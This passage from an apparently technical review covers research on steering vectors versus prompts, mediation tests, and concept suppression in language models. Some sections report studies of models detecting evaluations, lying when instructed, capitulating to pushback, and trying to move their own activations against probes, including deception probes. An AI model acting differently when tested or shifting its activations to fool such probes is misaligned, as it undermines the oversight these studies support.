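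A side experiment by Bigelow and colleagues suggests that prompting and steering can add up neatly in the model's answers without making the same change to its activations. They recomputed the steering vector for psychopathy with examples placed before the question, and a single example turned the vector sharply away from its original direction. When they scaled the vectors to the same length, those computed with examples steered less well than the one computed without any. They call this result counter-intuitive and don't explain it.

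### Why no prompt reproduces a steered activation exactly

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether any prompt can give a model exactly the activation that a steering vector produces. They prove that, almost surely, no prompt can. The function from prompts to activations is therefore not surjective, meaning that it does not reach every point in the activation space.

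A model has a finite vocabulary, so someone could in principle list all possible prompts one after another, even with no limit on their length. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token. Activation space is continuous, so the points on this list take up none of its volume. For example, if prompts could reach only the whole numbers on a line, moving a random distance from one whole number would have zero probability of landing on another.

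But developers do not choose steering vectors at random. They compute them from the model's own activations, and the difference between two whole numbers always leads from one whole number to another. The proof has to rule out a coincidence of this kind. For a steered prompt and one candidate prompt, Mishra and colleagues define

g(Θ) = ‖steered activation − candidate's activation‖²

where Θ stands for all of the model's parameters. A match means that g(Θ) = 0. The proof then takes four steps:

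1. If the model is built from sufficiently smooth functions, g is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals an infinite polynomial.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
3. A single choice of parameters with g(Θ) above zero rules out the first possibility. When the two tokens being compared are at different positions, for instance, Mishra and colleagues switch off all the layers so that each activation records only its token's position.
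4. Random initial parameters therefore have zero probability of giving a match with this candidate. Because the candidates form a list, their probabilities still add up to zero.

The result assumes that the initial parameters come from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and that training takes a finite number of steps. Mishra and colleagues extend it to trained models using a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that such training almost surely keeps the activations of different prompts distinct.

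For difference-of-means vectors, the proof also assumes at least two prompts on each side of the contrast. The prompts must not all have the same length, and those on one side must not all share a token at the same position. Chat prompts violate this last assumption as written because they all use the same template. This probably doesn't matter, since anything the template adds equally to both sides cancels when researchers subtract the averages.

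Someone could still design a vector that turns one prompt's activation into another's at a particular token. Mishra and colleagues prove that if the same vector also acts on the next token, the resulting activation will almost surely differ from the other prompt's activation there.

### Trying to turn steered activations back into prompts

A proof about exact equality doesn't show how large the mismatch is in practice. Mishra and colleagues measured the mismatch on Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B, using one vector for refusal and another for an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts each.

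The first test used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. Starting at the first position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces a matching activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt tested.

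That failure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The first token can attend only to itself, so its activation has only one possible value for each token in the vocabulary, and a steered activation was very unlikely to equal any of them. The algorithm also searches only for prompts of the same length as the original, so it can't find the obvious candidate, which is the same question with an instruction in front of it.

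When forced to pick the closest token each time, the algorithm usually reconstructed the original prompt, and the model responded to the reconstruction as if nobody had steered it. Even quite strong steering left the activations closer to those of the original prompt than to those of any other prompt the algorithm tried. So the available prompt whose activations are closest to the steered ones can still fail to produce the steered behaviour at all.

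The second experiment allowed longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before a test question and compared the resulting activations with the steered ones, using the same reply text in both cases. On the Llama model, the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as the number of examples grew, even though the model refused less often, as it did under steering. On the other two models, the distance increased only slightly.

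Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the vector work by different mechanisms. However, they measured success by the absence of typical refusal phrases, and in one sample response to a prompt with 64 examples, the model did not refuse but drifted to a harmless topic. The behaviours had therefore converged only in the narrow sense that the model stopped using those phrases.

The distance between activations is also a poor test of mechanism, because it includes everything the examples change. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for the concept and one for everything else. It is (0, 0) for the question alone, (3, 0) with steering and (3, 5) with examples. The examples change the concept as much as the steering vector does, but the activation with examples is 5 away from the steered one, while the activation for the question alone is only 3 away. Measuring each activation's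 component along the steering vector would have tested the claim more directly.

In a smaller experiment, Mishra and colleagues put a steered reply in the prompt and told the Llama model to copy it. The model reproduced the reply word for word, but its activations did not match the steered ones, so the same text can come from different internal states.

Mishra and colleagues, replying to Bigelow and colleagues, accept the belief-updating account as a useful abstraction but deny that steering and in-context examples are mechanistically equivalent. The two positions are compatible, because Bigelow and colleagues' formula requires only that both routes shift the same log-odds, and many different activations can have the same log-odds. The theorem does rule out the stronger claim that a steered model is an exact stand-in for a prompted one, so steering may produce a behaviour that no prompt would.

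### How close is close enough?

Mishra and colleagues leave open whether some prompt can produce an activation very close to a steered one. They also note that their theorem does not cover quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory.

Even at ordinary precision, the theorem's counting argument cannot rule out an exact match on a real computer. An activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more prompts of 4,000 tokens than that. This does not show that an exact match exists. In practice, a 4-bit version of the Llama model gave results much like those of the original.

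In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) tested prompts meant to nearly match an activation edit. Akar built a vector for answering in German and added it at four layers, at the template tokens between the user's question and the reply. Akar then ran an automated search for text that, when added to the question, would bring the activations at those tokens close to the steered ones. The table shows how often each model answered in German on 30 English questions, using text found separately for each question.

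| Model | German answers with the added text |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 87% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 97% |
| Qwen3 4B | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% |

On Gemma, adding the vector itself at the same tokens worked in 90% of cases, so the text was almost as effective as the edit it imitated. The activations never matched exactly, but for this behaviour, at least, an exact match was unnecessary.

The text might have worked by asking for German in some form, and the similar activations might have been a side effect. To test the link in the other direction, Akar recorded how the text changed Gemma's activations at the template tokens, removed the text and added the recorded change as a steering vector. This produced German answers in 50% to 80% of cases, depending on the steering strength and whether Akar averaged the vectors over all the questions. Much of the text's effect could therefore pass through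 those few activations.

Matching the steered activations more closely did not always produce more of the behaviour. Akar replaced the added words with freely adjustable vectors, which could get closer to those activations than real words. On Qwen3 1.7B, the success rate at the same steering strength was only 70%, because the model often returned nothing. Akar's refusal experiments also produced weaker and more mixed results. The language of a reply may be an unusually easy case, since a short instruction can specify it completely.

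Changing the edit can also narrow the gap. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers form a loop, in the order of the week. A straight line from one day to another cuts across the inside of this loop, where the model's activations do not normally lie.

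Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day to another in 50 small steps, along the straight line or along the loop. On the straight line, the model's answer jumped between non-adjacent days, and at times tokens that were not days became more likely than any single day. Along the loop, the answer passed through the days in order, with probabilities like those the model gives without an edit. The same held for months, letters and ages.

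Points on the loop between the averages may not exactly match the activations from any prompt, so the theorem may apply to them too. But an edit that stays near natural activations seems less likely to produce behaviour that no prompt could produce. The method works only for concepts whose values form a known shape, and it is unclear what shape, if any, a trait like sycophancy would have.

### Prefix steering

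The previous comparisons are attempts to match a prompt's activations with those of an edit. *One Token Can Be Enough* instead starts with what later tokens receive from the prompt and from the edit. It studies prefix steering, which edits activations only at the final token of the prompt and, sometimes, the first few tokens of the reply.

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and takes the weighted average of their values, the vectors it copies from them. Adding a word to the prompt adds another item to this average. Editing an existing token's activations can have the same effect if that token then contributes what it and the added word would have contributed together.

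Take a simplified case in which values are single numbers. The last token of a question has weight 1 and value 2, and the rest of the text has weight 4 and value 0. An added prompt token has weight 3 and value 6. The head's output with the added token is

(1 × 2 + 3 × 6 + 4 × 0) / (1 + 3 + 4) = 2.5

Without the added token, an edit can give the last token the combined weight of 4 and the average value of 5:

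(4 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (4 + 4) = 2.5

The paper proves that such an edit exists if some change to the token's activation alters its attention weight but not its value vector. The proof covers one attention head in one layer and holds all other activations fixed. A real layer has many heads, and a single edit might not work for all of them.

The match also becomes less exact as the text continues, because each new token weights the earlier ones differently. The proof shows that the error grows at most in proportion to how much the new token's weighting differs from the original along the relevant directions. Measurements on OLMo 3 7B followed this pattern. The error also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or edited tokens, so a single added word is much easier to match than a long instruction.

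The edit constructed in the proof is specific to one prompt and one context. But on OLMo 3 7B, the edit needed to imitate a safety instruction pointed partly in the same direction as an ordinary difference-of-means vector for safety, which gave the researchers reason to try ordinary vectors in prefix steering.

The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and edited one or five tokens. These short edits often kept much of their control on the five tasks, which covered safety, sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. In the formatting tasks, the model first had to reason through the problem, so the edit affected text written long after the edit had ended.

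As with the refusal that began with "Sorry", the edit's effect could have lasted through attention, as an instruction's does, or through the opening words of the reply. The formatting results make it less likely that the opening word alone is responsible, but the model could have mentioned the format early in its reasoning and followed that mention later.

Prompting and steering are not interchangeable, even if attention carries both an instruction and an edit forward. Prompts worked well when the model had to put its final answer in a box, a common convention in maths datasets, but steering worked better when the answer had to be in plain text. The researchers suggest that the models already tended to box their answers, so the instruction to use plain text had to counteract that tendency.

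## Does an instruction work through the mechanism the finding identified?

A prompt and an edit can produce the same behaviour with different activations, so an instruction can succeed without using the finding that inspired it. Suppose a developer has found a concept direction for flattery and, as a test, tells the model to flatter users. To show that the instruction works through the direction, the developer has to establish three separate claims:

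1. Behaviour: the model flatters users more often when it gets the instruction.
2. Movement: the instruction raises the component of the model's activations along the direction.
3. Mediation: the model flatters more because that component rose.

A change in the component after an instruction does not show that the instruction works through it. Flattering words probably raise the component by themselves. The rise would then be a result of the flattery rather than its cause, and it would appear in any flattering reply, whatever led the model to write it.

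### The mediation test

The mediation test holds the component along v at its no-instruction value while the instruction stays in the prompt. To find that value at each step, the experimenter runs the model over the same text without the instruction. In the run with the instruction, the experimenter then puts that value back:

h′ = h + (c − h · v)v

Here v has length one and c is the component along v when the prompt lacks the instruction. Nulling, which sets the component to zero, is cruder than this edit because the component's normal value may be far from zero.

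The numbers in this example are invented.

| Condition | Replies that flatter the user |
|---|---|
| No instruction | 10% |
| Instruction | 70% |
| Instruction, with the component held at its no-instruction value | 55% |

The instruction adds 60 percentage points. It still adds 45 when the component cannot move, so the remaining 15 depend on the direction:

share through the direction = (70 − 55) / (70 − 10) = 0.25

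A quarter of the instruction's effect passes through the direction.

The experimenter can also run the test in reverse, by leaving out the instruction and setting the component to the value it would have had with the instruction. If flattery then rose from 10% to 25%, changing the component alone would be enough to produce a quarter of the instruction's effect.

The two versions can disagree if the model has backup pathways. Suppose the instruction sends two signals, one along the direction and one elsewhere, and either alone is enough to cause flattery. Holding the direction still would leave the flattery unchanged, because the other signal would still cause it, so the share would be zero. The reverse test would show that the direction can also cause flattery.

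The share will also be too low if the direction captures only part of the concept, or if the experimenter holds it at only one layer, because later layers can still attend to the instruction and raise the component again. Holding it at every layer prevents this but disturbs the model more. The model may then flatter less only because its replies have deteriorated, which would make the share too high. The experimenter therefore also needs to hold random directions in the same way and check that the replies remain coherent.

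The result of such a test depends heavily on which direction the experimenter holds fixed. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built directions for risk-taking in nine ways and added them to the activations of four open models. They measured the models' choices in two gambling games and their answers to two questionnaires. Directions built from descriptions of personality shifted the questionnaire answers more than random directions did in 31 of 40 tests, but shifted the choices in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own choices shifted the choices in all 16 tests and had little effect on the questionnaires. An experimenter who held only a personality direction fixed might therefore see an instruction to take risks still work, and wrongly conclude that it bypasses the model's internal mechanism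 for risk.

A direction can also include more than the concept. Kocielnik and colleagues built directions from instructions such as "Take maximum risks", and these directions changed both choices and questionnaire answers. After the researchers removed the parts associated with surface cues, such as picking larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on choices remained. In a mediation test using the original direction, an effect that came mostly from surface cues could therefore look like an effect of risk-taking.

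### Do instructions move the direction?

Much of the work on whether instructions move a model's activations along concept directions uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a language model first reads a description of a trait and writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations under the two kinds of prompt. The activation's component along this vector at the last token of a prompt predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait. The model has not written anything at that point, so the reply cannot have caused the shift along the vector.

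Some of this movement is guaranteed, because the vector points in the direction the system prompts moved the activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the same procedure for 240 traits, then kept only those for which enough pairs of prompts changed the trait's judged strength by at least 50 points out of 100. This filter is a sensible way to get good vectors, but it excludes instructions that failed to change the behaviour.

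*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested system prompts that asked for a trait at five levels, with five prompts per level written by the language model Haiku. Scores based on the persona vector rose roughly linearly with the level requested.

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, avoided the circularity by building their directions from example replies to people seeking emotional support. They scored replies from 0 to 2 on each of three aspects of empathy: acknowledging the person's feelings, showing understanding of the situation, and inviting the person to say more. For each aspect, they built a difference-of-means vector from high- and low-scoring replies. Adding this vector at layer 15 raised that aspect's score on all three models tested.

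They then gave the models persona prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, "You are a cynical person" lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by 0.55, while subtracting the corresponding vector lowered it by only 0.215. Across the three models, the cynical persona lowered the score by up to 0.74, yet no persona changed the cosine between the activations and the direction by more than 0.055. On Llama and Mistral, steering with the vector moved the score and the cosine together, so the cosine could be used to detect shifts along the direction.

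Together, the three empathy directions accounted for about 3% of the squared size of the average shift that a persona caused, compared with about 0.07% expected for three random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. They could have carried more than 3% of the change in empathy, because a small movement along an influential direction can have a large effect. Most of the shift clearly lay outside these directions, but only a mediation test could show how much that part contributed to the change in behaviour.

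Most of the personas, such as "engineer", also had no explicit connection to empathy. The score and the cosine moved together most clearly for the cynical persona, so an instruction that names a concept may move that concept's direction more than these averages suggest.

### Evaluation awareness

A concept can be present in the activations without appearing in the text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then tested it on new prompts from a benchmark and from real users. Using the direction at the best layer of each of six models, they could tell a benchmark prompt from a user prompt more than 70% of the time. The two sets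 of prompts also differed in topic, style and length, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

The models rarely mentioned being in a test. GPT-5.4 scored their replies to 1,000 benchmark prompts from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for adapting strategically to the test. At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The direction did not predict well which replies would score higher. Its correlation with the judge's scores stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and on four of the six models its best correlation was lower than that of random directions. However, nearly all the scores were the same, which limited how high the correlation could be.

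Editing the activations had a clearer effect. When Heidari and colleagues moved them toward the test side of the direction, the average score rose by up to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points on three models. On a fourth, the results were irregular and many replies were empty. Moving the activations the other way did not reliably lower the score, but the score was already close to zero.

Prompts can move this direction too, since Heidari and colleagues defined it as the average difference between two kinds of prompt. But they used only activation edits to try to control what the models said, so their results don't show whether telling a model it is talking to a real user would change its replies, or whether any change would pass through the direction.

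### Mediation tests on prompted behaviour

There are few published mediation tests of prompted behaviour. The closest ones test larger parts of the model or a different kind of prompt. None of them keeps the instruction in place while holding a previously identified concept direction at the value it has without the instruction.

Researchers more often establish the two links separately. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, told models that the capital of France is New York, then asked for the capital. They measured how strongly each answer was present in the activations by inserting the activations into a separate run of the model and checking which answer appeared in its text. On Gemma 3 27B, the median balance between the two answers, where negative numbers favour the false answer,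 was −0.01 with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge and −0.49 with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative. In a separate experiment, edits that strengthened one answer steered the model's final choice with success rates of 66.7% to 85.4%.

So the instruction moves the balance, and the balance can influence the choice. But this does not show how much of the instruction's effect on the choice comes from moving the balance. The edits may change the activations far more than the instruction does, and the instruction may also influence the choice in other ways. The measurements also include the model's written reasoning, so the balance may partly reflect what the model has already written.

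Campbell, Ren and Guo came closer to the full test in *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023). They asked Llama 2 70B Chat whether simple statements were true, using either an ordinary system prompt or an instruction to lie. They then kept the instruction to lie but replaced the outputs of 46 attention heads at the last 25 tokens with those from the honest run. They also did the reverse.

| Condition | Correct answers about science |
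|---|---|
| Honest prompt | 96.2% |
| Instruction to lie | 4.4% |
| Instruction to lie, with 46 heads from the honest run | 83.0% |
| Honest prompt, with 46 heads from the lying run | 19.5% |

The formula gives (83.0 − 4.4) / (96.2 − 4.4), so about 86% of the instruction's effect passed through the 46 heads, which are 0.9% of the model's total. The reverse replacement produced 84% of the effect. Campbell and colleagues had chosen the heads using 50 of the science statements, and the heads mattered less on other topics. The share was 69% to 81% for statements about cities, companies and animals. For inventions, replacing the heads brought accuracy to only 40.2%, compared with 81.1% under the honest prompt.

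The 46 heads are a small part of the model, but they produce 46 × 128 = 5,888 numbers per token, while fixing the activation along a concept direction sets only one. Replacing that many numbers may have copied the honest run's answer into the lying run without affecting whatever made the model lie.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, instead set 12 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B to zero. The model, when told to lie, then gave false answers only about as often as it normally does by mistake. They also found that the template tokens just before the reply attend to the subject of the question around layer 10 and to words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12, and that the last token then collects the result around layer 13. Blocking attention to either the subject or the word "lie" disrupted the lying. The instruction evidently depends on a small set of components,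 but they searched for the heads whose removal reduced lying most, so they were not testing a mechanism identified beforehand.

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) examined how prompted preferences take effect in models that simulate users. Changing one part of a persona could affect choices that should have depended on another part. Stating a definite preference about that other part kept the choices stable, but stating that the user was neutral did not. Replacing the neutral statement's value vectors with those of the definite statement reduced the unwanted influence by 87.3% to 99.3% on five models. Swapping only the attention weights had smaller and inconsistent effects. The preference therefore works mainly by changing what later tokens copy from the statement. However, the value vectors contain everything the model copies from it, so the swap does not identify a particular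 concept.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested a specific direction in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, but the prompt contained pushback from a user instead of an instruction. Models answered trivia questions, and the user then objected, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers built a direction from the difference between cases where a model switched to a wrong answer and cases where it kept the right one. Nulling this direction at every layer of Qwen 2.5 7B reduced switching by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3), or about 27%.

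Nulling had no clear effect on Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where the directions separated the two kinds of case less well. But the confidence interval for the smaller Qwen model includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so the two Qwen models may differ less than it seems. Aamir and Bin Adil set the component to zero instead of holding it at its value without pushback, so the 27% is not exactly a mediated share.

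Researchers have also used mediation analysis to study an activation edit. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B toward higher or lower confidence, which changed how often it declined to answer. The analysis attributed most of this effect to a shift in confidence between the possible answers and the option to decline, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The same analysis could compare an edit with an instruction to answer only when certain.

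*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) provides three datasets of paired prompts suitable for such tests. The prompts in each pair differ only in their instructions, which line up token by token, so an experimenter can swap activations between the two runs one position at a time.

### Asking a model to move a direction

All these experiments use prompts to request or provoke a behaviour, and any movement along a direction is a side effect. In-context neurofeedback uses prompts to request the movement itself, so it is the most direct test of whether a model can shift its activations along a particular direction on request. It adapts a neuroscience technique in which people see a score based on their brain activity and learn to change that activity.

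Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, showed each model up to 256 sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, labelled 0 or 1 according to the component of the model's own activations along a chosen direction. The researchers then told the model to imitate one of the labels. In the explicit task, the model wrote a new sentence. In the implicit task, the researchers supplied a random sentence as the model's reply, so the model could change its activations only by processing that sentence differently.

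One of the directions came from a probe for morality. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families could move their activations as requested in both tasks, but they moved them much less in the implicit one. They had the most control over the morality direction, and more over the leading principal components than over later ones. Control generally increased with model size and layer depth. In the explicit task, Llama 3.1 70B could sometimes push its activations along the morality direction beyond their usual range.

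The control was not very selective, though. Prompts that targeted a leading principal component usually moved that component less than prompts that targeted other directions did. So even when a model can move a direction on request, asking it to may not be the best way to move that direction.

### The objection from sentence choice

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues objected in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (September 2026) that a model can succeed at the explicit task without any access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people, the model can write another one like them, and its words alone will raise the morality component. An outside reader could work out the same strategy from the conversation.

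They extend the objection to the implicit task. The model may be preparing to write a moral sentence, and traces of this plan may remain in its activations when the researchers supply a different sentence.

If the component along the direction rises only because of the words the model has already written, the rise is a result of the behaviour, and the instruction cannot be working through that direction. The instruction could be working through it if the rise reflects a plan, because a plan is an internal change that comes before the words and might cause them.

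To rule out both strategies, Aoki and colleagues had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model saw a score from 0 to 100 from a probe on its activations. The prompt told the model to maximise the score without explaining what it measured. With the sentiment probe, for example, a higher score meant that the activations looked more positive in some sessions and more negative in others. A model that could control its activations should move them in opposite directions in the two cases, but the sentiment probe's output rose in both. It also rose when the scores were random.

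The two kinds of session still differed somewhat. The researchers made 120 comparisons across four models, three datasets, five layers and two measures (the probe's output and the model's own classification of the sentence). In 45, the difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction. But all the effects were small (less than half a standard deviation for the probe's output) and inconsistent. Qwen3 8B accounted for 19 of the significant results, and the larger Qwen3 32B for only 6.

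### Separating three explanations

In October 2026, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested three explanations for a score that moves as requested:

- Pattern learning: the conversation reveals which sentences change the score, and the model writes more of them.
- Self-access: the model chooses its sentences using information about its own activations.
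- Internal adjustment: the model changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

In the first experiment, one model wrote sentences that were scored using either its own activations or another model's. If self-access helps, a model should do better when writing for itself than for others. Each of five models wrote for all five, using 42 measures of activations. Most of the measures had no obvious connection to meaning, so that they would be hard to guess from the text. Each measure was scaled so that 100 points separated the 1st and 99th percentiles of a reference set of sentences.

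After 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the requested direction, and Qwen3.5 27B had moved its own by 11. The other three models moved theirs by no more than one point. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts. After adjusting for estimates of how skilled each writer was and how easily each model's scores moved, Baldelli and colleagues found that no model had a significant advantage when writing for itself, and so found no evidence of self-access. Pattern learning explains at least part of Gemma's and Qwen's success.

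The second experiment used the same fixed sentence as the reply at every turn, so the model could control the score only by adjusting its internal state. Baldelli and colleagues compared sessions in which the model was asked for a higher score with sessions in which it was asked for a lower one, and used sessions with random scores to correct for drift. The table shows the gap between the higher and lower sessions after 30 turns.

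| Model | Gap between raising and lowering |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1.8 points |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 1.1 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.4 points |
| Seven other models | Within 0.2 points of zero |

The gap combines movement in both directions, so a gap of 1.8 points means an average of 0.9 points each way. When the models could choose their own sentences, Qwen3.5 27B moved its scores about twelve times as far, and Gemma more than a hundred times as far. Three of the ten models therefore do adjust internally, but the effect is very weak compared with choosing suitable words.

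In half the conditions, the prompt explained how the researchers computed the score, much as a developer might describe an interpretability finding in a prompt. The explanation made no difference to the two Qwen models, but Gemma's small effect appeared only when it was included.

Baldelli and colleagues repeated the fixed-sentence experiment with probes for deception and five other concepts, using eight models. Only Qwen3.5 27B moved the scores as requested, and only when the prompt did not reveal what the probe detected. The change was about one point and came from raising the scores. When the prompt named the concept and suggested an internal strategy, some other models' scores moved slightly in the wrong direction. Letting the models reason before the fixed sentence gave them no lasting control over the scores.

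Ordinary instructions can still change activations along concept directions. In Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements, a sycophantic instruction strongly changed the activations at some tokens. Flattery is a familiar behaviour, whereas in neurofeedback the model has to change a number while repeating a sentence that may be unrelated to it. But the neurofeedback results suggest that describing a direction to a model gives it little ability to move that direction on its own. A developer who needs a specific internal change should measure whether the instruction produces it, or make the change with an activation edit.

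## Does telling a model to avoid a concept remove it internally?

Telling a model to avoid a concept can keep the word out of its replies, but usually does not remove the concept from its activations. The instruction must name or imply what it forbids, so it adds the concept to the model's input. Nulling subtracts a component of the activation without mentioning the concept. Prompting and editing activations therefore differ more on suppression than on any other task, although nulling a single direction may not remove the concept either.

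The usual comparison is with a 1987 psychology experiment. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked people to try not to think of a white bear for five minutes and to ring a bell whenever they did. They could not suppress the thought. When later asked to think about the bear, they thought of it more than people who had been asked to do so from the start. For language models, this raises the question of whether a forbidden concept persists internally, and the separate question of whether forbidding it makes it stronger.

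### Reading a forbidden concept

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied persistence. They built a library of 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and self-harm, with names, indirect descriptions and example sentences for each. Some of the sentences without the concept were deliberately close to it in meaning, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the topic. They trained probes on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, then applied them to 136 prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", each in five versions:

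| Condition | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing |
| Mentioned | A request to include a white bear |
| Forbidden by name | "Do not mention white bear" |
| Forbidden by description | A ban on mentioning or alluding to a large white Arctic mammal |
| Unrelated ban | "Do not mention flowers" |

The probe's score runs from 0 to 1. The next table shows the layer with the largest gap between the forbidden-by-name and absent conditions, for three ways of choosing which tokens to read.

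| Tokens read | Layer | Absent | Forbidden by name | Forbidden by description | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.667 | 0.604 | 0.366 |
| Average of all tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.792 | 0.664 | 0.761 |
| Tokens tied to the concept | 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.556 | 0.873 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that forbidden concepts are generally far easier to read than absent ones, but somewhat harder to read than openly mentioned ones. The early layers in the table don't show this second difference. From layer 8 onwards, the mentioned condition scored 0.02 to 0.07 higher than the forbidden one on the tokens tied to the concept.

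The last-token gap of 0.278 at layer 3 may be due to how the prompts are worded. The ban ends with the concept's name, whereas the request to include it ends with "in the description", so the last token is closer to the name in the ban than in the request. This could also explain why openly mentioning the concept scored no higher than leaving it out. The gap peaked within the first four layers and then shrank.

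### How much of the signal is the word itself?

At layer 0, the activations are just the input tokens' embeddings. On the tokens tied to the concept, the probe's score at this layer was 0.802 whether the prompt forbade or requested the concept, and 0.219 when the prompt didn't mention it. This gap of 0.583 is almost as large as the 0.588 gap at the final layer, so much of the signal at these tokens could come from the word being in the prompt.

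In one condition, Ramnauth and Scassellati gave three models a prompt that forbade the concept by describing it instead of naming it. They averaged the scores over all tokens and layers.

| Model | Absent | Forbidden by description | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 |

So the probes work without the name. But a description of a polar bear still refers to a polar bear, and the experiment didn't test the same description without the instruction to avoid it, so we can't tell whether the words "do not" raised the score, lowered it or made no difference.

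Even with that comparison, a model may not use a concept that can be read from its activations, as in Guo and colleagues' toy case. Ramnauth and Scassellati call their evidence correlational.

### Attention and leakage

Ramnauth and Scassellati expected a ban to draw more attention to the forbidden concept. On average, a ban drew slightly less attention to the concept than an open mention did, about 1.0% of total attention compared with 1.2%. It drew about as much as an unrelated ban, though that comparison used only seven pairs of prompts.

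Some heads attended to the concept more under the ban. The largest increase over an open mention was 6.8 percentage points, in a head at layer 14. The same head had the largest increase over an unrelated ban, but that evidence is weaker. The five heads listed for that comparison had p-values between 0.004 and 0.016, and about ten of Llama's 1,024 heads would fall below 0.01 by chance.

Another test checked whether the concept leaks into replies that avoid the word, by measuring how close each reply's meaning was to the concept.

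| Condition | Replies naming the concept | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Unrelated ban | 12.3% | 0.299 |
| Forbidden by name | 0% | 0.284 |
| Forbidden by description | 0% | 0.282 |
| Mentioned | 48.3% | 0.395 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret the small rise in similarity from 0.275 to 0.284 as leakage. However, forbidding an unrelated concept raised the similarity more, so the rise may come from prohibitions in general.

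The 0% figures may also be misleading, because the researchers excluded replies that named the concept despite a ban. The forbidden-by-name condition has 375 replies, while the conditions without exclusions have 408. If all 33 missing replies named the concept, the true rate would be about 8%, close to the 10% without any ban. Excluding them would also lower the average similarity under the bans, so the exclusions bias both comparisons.

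### Reading the concept while the model writes something else

Reading only the tokens the model writes better separates the concept from the word in the prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a suitable test, in which the model is told to think, or not to think, about something while it copies an unrelated sentence.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this test on Claude models, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. The lens gives each word in the vocabulary a direction, based on how much a small change in an activation affects the model's tendency to say that word now or later, averaged over many texts. The researchers recorded how often the concept became the lens's top word while the model copied.

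When the prompt didn't mention the concept, it almost never appeared in the model's activations. Telling the model not to think about the concept left it there about as often as merely mentioning it did. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often on every model tested, though it still sometimes appeared. A developer might therefore do better to call a topic irrelevant than to forbid it, but the test measured activations during copying, not whether unwanted content appeared in ordinary replies.

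*Measuring activation control in LLMs* found more complete suppression. It measured the component of 25 models' activations along a difference-of-means direction for each concept. In most models, this component stayed at about the same level when the model was told not to think about the concept as when it was given no instruction. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* also found it near the no-instruction level, but often slightly above.

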